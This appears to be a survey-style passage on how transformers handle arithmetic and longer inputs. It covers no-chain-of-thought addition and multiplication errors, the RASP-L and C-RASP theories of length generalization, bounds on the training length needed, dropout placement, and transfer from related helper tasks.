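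Later models still make mistakes when they have to answer at once. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked 2025 models to add two numbers and write only the answer, using 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that did the arithmetic itself, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, though it sometimes failed to use the code or copied the result incorrectly.

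Two types of error explained 87.9% of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted by a few places. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, and any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. In a close carry error, the model gets a carry wrong where the column total is 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying. For example, the tens column in 2,748 + 6,557 totals 10, and missing its carry gives 9,205.

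Close carry errors are roughly independent. Bie and colleagues fitted a formula in which each close carry goes wrong with the same probability p, so a sum with n of them is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so with p at 2%, a 100-digit sum would have about 20 of them and be right 67% of the time. The fit was good but not perfect, because several models were less likely to make an error at the last close carry. This suggests that large models have mostly learned how to add, and that errors at individual steps limit their accuracy on long sums.

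Multiplication without written steps reaches its limit much sooner. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, but five-digit ones are beyond even the strongest models. Meaningless filler tokens raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Filler tokens are the same for every problem, so they can't store intermediate results. They let the layers work on more positions in parallel, which helps with the many small products in a multiplication, but they don't add sequential steps.

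The limit also applies to newer and much stronger models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) measured how long a task GPT-6 Astra can complete without a written chain of thought, based on the time people need for the task. The model did poorly on Sudoku, the arithmetic puzzle KenKen and chess puzzles, which all involve trying out a possibility and following its consequences through many steps.

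Results on longer products are much better, though they come from less controlled tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four digits and every model failed at 15. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of 67 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly in June 2026. The test asked for seven products five times each, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Products of numbers with such regular patterns may have appeared in the training data, so random numbers would be a better test.

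If the models in the informal test answered without a calculator, the products models can handle have grown from three digits in 2023 to nine in 2026. None of these tests had the newest reasoning models multiply random numbers of 20 digits or more with tools switched off, so they don't show at what length step-by-step multiplication now breaks down.

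## Which tasks carry over to longer inputs, and what training they need

Transformers that learn to count from one number to another can often do it over sequences twice as long as any in their training data. But those that learn to tell whether a short row of bits contains an odd number of ones usually fail on longer rows, although that task looks just as simple. One explanation is that a transformer's layers suit some procedures better than others, so a model should extend to longer inputs when a single short procedure that suits its layers solves the task at every length.

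### Tasks with a short program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, the paper that introduced index hints. They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, whose operations match what transformer layers can do. A line of a program can change each element of a sequence separately, or it can imitate an attention layer, where each position compares itself with the earlier ones and takes the average, minimum or maximum of the values where the comparison holds. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

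According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to work on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets both conditions. The model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A program can choose each token from the two numbers and the last token. If the last token is the symbol that closes the prompt, the program writes the first number. If the last token is the second number, it writes the end marker. Otherwise it adds one to the last token. These steps are the same at any length. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100, and those trained on up to 60 or more managed 150, the longest length tested. Starting and end points ranged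 from 0 to 155 throughout training, so only the lengths were new. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not extend to longer sequences at all, probably because the rule "stop after that many numbers" also fits their training data.

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, has no short RASP-L program because the loop that solves it updates a running answer once for every bit. Adding up all the bits at once takes fewer steps, but longer inputs produce totals larger than any in training. On inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training, the models did no better than guessing.

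Parity became learnable when the model wrote down its running answer. With a letter in front of each bit, the prompt a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 leads to the answer "+ c − d +", where + means even and − means odd. Each new sign depends only on the previous one. Every run trained on up to 40 bits was perfect on 50 bits.

Written steps can also hurt if they are harder to compute than the answer. A short program can find the most frequent symbol in a sequence, and models that answered directly did well on longer sequences. Even after training on sequences of at most 10 symbols, the median model got half of the 60-symbol sequences right. A scratchpad that seems natural to a person requires a longer program, and models that used it did worse.

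Addition shows why variety in the training data matters. With index hints, models could add random numbers longer than those in training, whether they wrote the first or the last digit of the answer first. On sums with the longest possible carry chains, only the models that started with the last digit could handle longer numbers. Models that started with the first digit could do so too after Hattie Zhou and colleagues made carry chains of every length equally common in training.

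The conjecture also correctly predicts a result that a preference for low-degree functions would not. A transformer was trained to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1, on inputs whose last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits this data ignores those five bits, but the transformer answered correctly when one of them was 0. The task can be solved with one line of RASP-L that searches for a zero anywhere in the input.

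The conjecture does not predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will generalize. There is no general way to find the shortest program that fits a set of examples, so not knowing of a program is weak evidence that none exists. RASP-L is also poorly suited to numerical procedures such as linear regression, so it has little relevance to the polynomial experiments.

### A proof for idealised training

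Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a more precisely defined language, C-RASP, for which one can prove that a task has no program. A C-RASP program can check which symbol stands at a position, count the earlier positions with some property, and add, subtract and compare these counts. It can use positions in only two ways, by looking back a fixed distance or by checking a repeating pattern, such as whether a position is even. Deciding whether a string has more a's than b's takes one comparison:

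(number of a's so far) > (number of b's so far).

Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each length n, picks a transformer that is correct on every input of length up to n/2 and is almost as simple as any such transformer can be. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends only on position. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n, twice the training length.

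The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length, like the spurious adder of Papazov and colleagues that stops at the fourth digit. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem doesn't give this length.

To show that no C-RASP program can solve a task, Huang and colleagues cut the input in half and work out how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. A C-RASP program can carry over only a fixed number of counts and similar summaries, which take up a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A count of up to 1,000 fits into 10 bits, but copying 1,000 random bits takes all 1,000. No C-RASP program can therefore copy arbitrary strings or add n-digit numbers. This result does not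 apply to index hints and Abacus embeddings, because they change the input or the positions. Copying is also possible if no symbol repeats, since the model can find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and write the one that followed it. A separate proof shows that no C-RASP program can compute parity.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and testing them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The models handled the longer inputs on the 13 languages for which the researchers found a program, and failed on the other four, for which they proved that no program exists. One of those four is very simple, consisting of the strings of a, b and e whose last symbol other than e is b. Recurrent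 networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next, did well on all 17.

The agreement is impressive, but the researchers chose the model settings by checking accuracy on lengths up to 100. The experiments show that at least one setting works on longer inputs, but others may not. The transformers in the theory also differ from ordinary ones, because they have no layer normalisation and multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

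*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, an extension that removes one limit of the original, its fixed set of symbols. This matters for methods such as index hints, which need new labels as the numbers get longer. The guarantee for C\*-RASP again assumes an idealised learner.

### How long the training inputs have to be

A guarantee for "sufficiently long" training inputs is more useful if we can compute that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked when this is possible. Suppose the correct program is known to be within some size limit. The length complexity is the smallest length such that any two programs within the limit that ever differ give different answers to some input up to that length. A learner with every correct answer up to that length could list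 all the programs within the limit, discard those that make a mistake, and be certain that any that remain are right on inputs of any length.

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute the length complexity of C-RASP, or even an upper bound on it, from program size. This holds even for programs of depth two, which count positions whose properties depend on other counts. It also holds for two-layer transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits but whose precision inside attention grows with the logarithm of the input length.

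The proof turns equations into programs. The equation 2 · 3 = 6, for example, becomes the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

which has two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program can check this pattern with counts alone. At every y, there must be as many more z's than Z's as there are x's, and at every Y the two must be equal again. By joining such strings, Yang and colleagues build, for any system of polynomial equations, a program that accepts some string only if the system has a solution in whole numbers. If the length complexity had a computable bound, one could try all strings up to that bound and find out whether a solution exists. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

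The situation is better for transformers that also round to a fixed number of bits inside attention, which can count only up to a threshold. Their length complexity is at most exponential in the size of the model, and Yang and colleagues proved that the worst case is exponential. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check whether the input contains at least 2ᵖ a's. If p is 16, the threshold is 65,536 and the correct answer for every shorter input is "no", so training on inputs of up to 60,000 symbols cannot distinguish this task from one where the answer is always "no".

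These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks can need far shorter training inputs. Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that the required length has a polynomial bound for programs of depth one. For deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, it grows only with the square of the largest constant allowed in the program. They also found a bound for some programs of depth two, but those programs can't include fixed offsets, such as "at most 4 more a's than b's", so this bound doesn't contradict the newer result.

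Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why trained transformers always break down at some length. The results support this only weakly, because the learner they study has to rule out every rival program, and a learner that prefers simple programs can choose the correct one without doing so.

### Longer examples or more of them

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the number of training examples trades off against their length. One of their tasks is to decide whether a string contains every symbol of an alphabet. With 15 symbols, a random string of length 15 contains them all about three times in a million, so one would need roughly 335,000 such strings to expect a single "yes". At length 62, about 80% of random strings contain them all.

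The general argument compares the trained transformer with a transformer that computes the right answer, and follows both through the same input. For fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, a machine that tracks whether the two have disagreed can only move forward, through at most C stages. In the alphabet task, the stages correspond to the symbols seen so far. In random text over s symbols, each new symbol moves the machine forward with probability at least 1/s until it reaches an end. A random string of length K therefore gets to the end with probability at least

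a(K) = the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with chance 1/s.

After training on N random strings of length up to K, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

D / (N · a(K)),

where D depends on the sizes of the two models, their precision and the required confidence. The next table applies this formula to an alphabet of two symbols and a machine with 20 stages. It assumes that 1,000 strings are enough when every string reaches the end.

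| Length of training strings | Chance of reaching the end, a(K) | Strings needed | Symbols needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 billion | 21 billion |
| 25 | 0.2% | 490,000 | 12 million |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20,000 | 610,000 |
| 40 | 56% | 1,800 | 71,000 |
| 50 | 94% | 1,100 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 100% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Increasing the length from 20 to 40 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000. Beyond 50, the added text is mostly wasted. Henry and colleagues proved that for some families of tasks no learner can do much better than this formula, so the trade-off isn't just the result of a loose proof.

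The guarantee covers two idealised learners. One accepts any model of a given size that fits the training data perfectly, and the other draws random weights until it finds a model that does. The guarantee is also limited to transformers with fixed precision, which can't compare the numbers of a's and b's at every length. The formula for C includes the number of values that one stored number can take. With the usual 32 bits, this makes the guaranteed C far too large for practical use, so the theory predicts the shape of the trade-off but not actual lengths.

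Henry and colleagues then trained small transformers in the ordinary way. Besides the alphabet task, they used one task that involves counting alternating blocks of a's and b's, and another that involves listing the symbols that have followed the current symbol earlier in the string. When test strings were five times as long as the training strings, the models needed far fewer training strings if those strings were longer. The settings that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest resources typically used fewer but longer strings. Harder versions of each task needed both longer strings and more of them. Model size mattered less, although extra layers clearly hurt performance on the alphabet task.

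The results include only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so some may come from a single run out of ten. Still, the pattern agrees with the older addition experiments, where training on longer sums helped but training on more sums of the same lengths didn't.

### Training for too long

More training can make language models worse at text lengths they haven't seen. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens. They tested them on 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks such as finding a planted piece of information. With weight decay, the models did best after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score 55% higher. By the end of training, at around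 80,000 steps, the score had fallen to almost half of its peak even without weight decay.

Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length. A test on texts of the training length would not reveal it.

Dropout, another standard remedy for overfitting, helped if they put it in the right place. During training, dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. Transformers usually apply it to a layer's output before the next normalisation step. The random zeros increase the typical size of the vector, so the normalisation shrinks it more in training than in use. The average input to the next layer then shrinks in training by a factor of

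1 / √(1 + κp/(1 − p)),

where κ is the mean square of the part that dropout affects, divided by that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = ½, the average is about 9% smaller in training than in use.

Applying dropout after the normalisation removes this mismatch but still makes the inputs more variable in training. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), a version that rescales and shifts the result so that the average and variance of each number stay the same.

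They tested these methods on SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, starting from a version trained on 4,000-token texts. They limited attention in some layers to the latest 4,000 tokens and trained the model on another billion tokens, still in 4,000-token texts. The "needle" test asks for one fact hidden in a long text.

| Further training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
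|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Without weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

All the dropout rows use p = 0.3. Finding a single fact extended to 64 times the training length, but the RULER average kept falling as the texts got longer. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length, from 83.5 to between 74 and 78. With smaller values of p, this score fell less, but performance didn't carry over to texts as long.

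Dropout also helped with longer inputs in Mamba2, a non-transformer language model that carries a fixed-size memory through the text instead of using attention. On a small copying task, Mamba2 got 33% of 150-symbol strings right with weight decay, 43% without weight decay and 69% with VPAD.

These results seem to conflict with the addition experiments of Yongchao Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely hurt extrapolation. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this kind of harm to where dropout is usually placed. Their explanation is plausible but remains to be shown for addition, because their main evidence comes from language models and the copying task.

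### Help from a longer related task

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs in one task by training on longer inputs in another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer transformers on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task did not generalize beyond 16 digits. Other models trained at the same time on two helper tasks with up to 32 digits, which were adding the digits in each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. The best of these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had trained on full addition only up to 16. Reversed subtraction also worked as a helper task. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits.

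The helper task has to be related to the main task. Long inputs alone are not enough, since nothing carried over when the helper was to copy the first of two long numbers, in the same format as addition. Unlike the successful helpers, copying one number doesn't require matching digits from the same column. Ordinary models also get this matching wrong on longer sums, so it is probably a large part of what carried over. The effect was weaker with only one of the two column tasks as a helper.

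The two training lengths also need to be fairly close. Cai and colleagues varied both from 4 to 256 digits and found that accuracy on the two tasks matched best when neither length was more than twice the other. They suggest that with a larger gap the model learns to treat the tasks differently depending on length. Because their measure compares the two tasks' accuracy curves, a good score doesn't always mean that the model extrapolated far.

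Models trained on the same data from different starting weights also varied in whether they extended to longer inputs, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated throughout training. Models with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating vectors, benefited more than models without any position encoding.

Cai and colleagues looked for signs that the two tasks share parts of the network. They replaced the output of each attention head with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. When the main task extended well to longer inputs, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the improvement.

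Cai and colleagues repeated the experiments with SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model, and saw the same effect. Pretraining on ordinary text may also help a model handle longer inputs. When they took versions of SmolLM-360M from different stages of its pretraining and trained each on short cases of reversed addition or maze-solving, the later versions handled longer cases of both tasks. Before this training, the pretrained model had scored close to zero on reversed addition, and the symbols for the maze squares were new to it.
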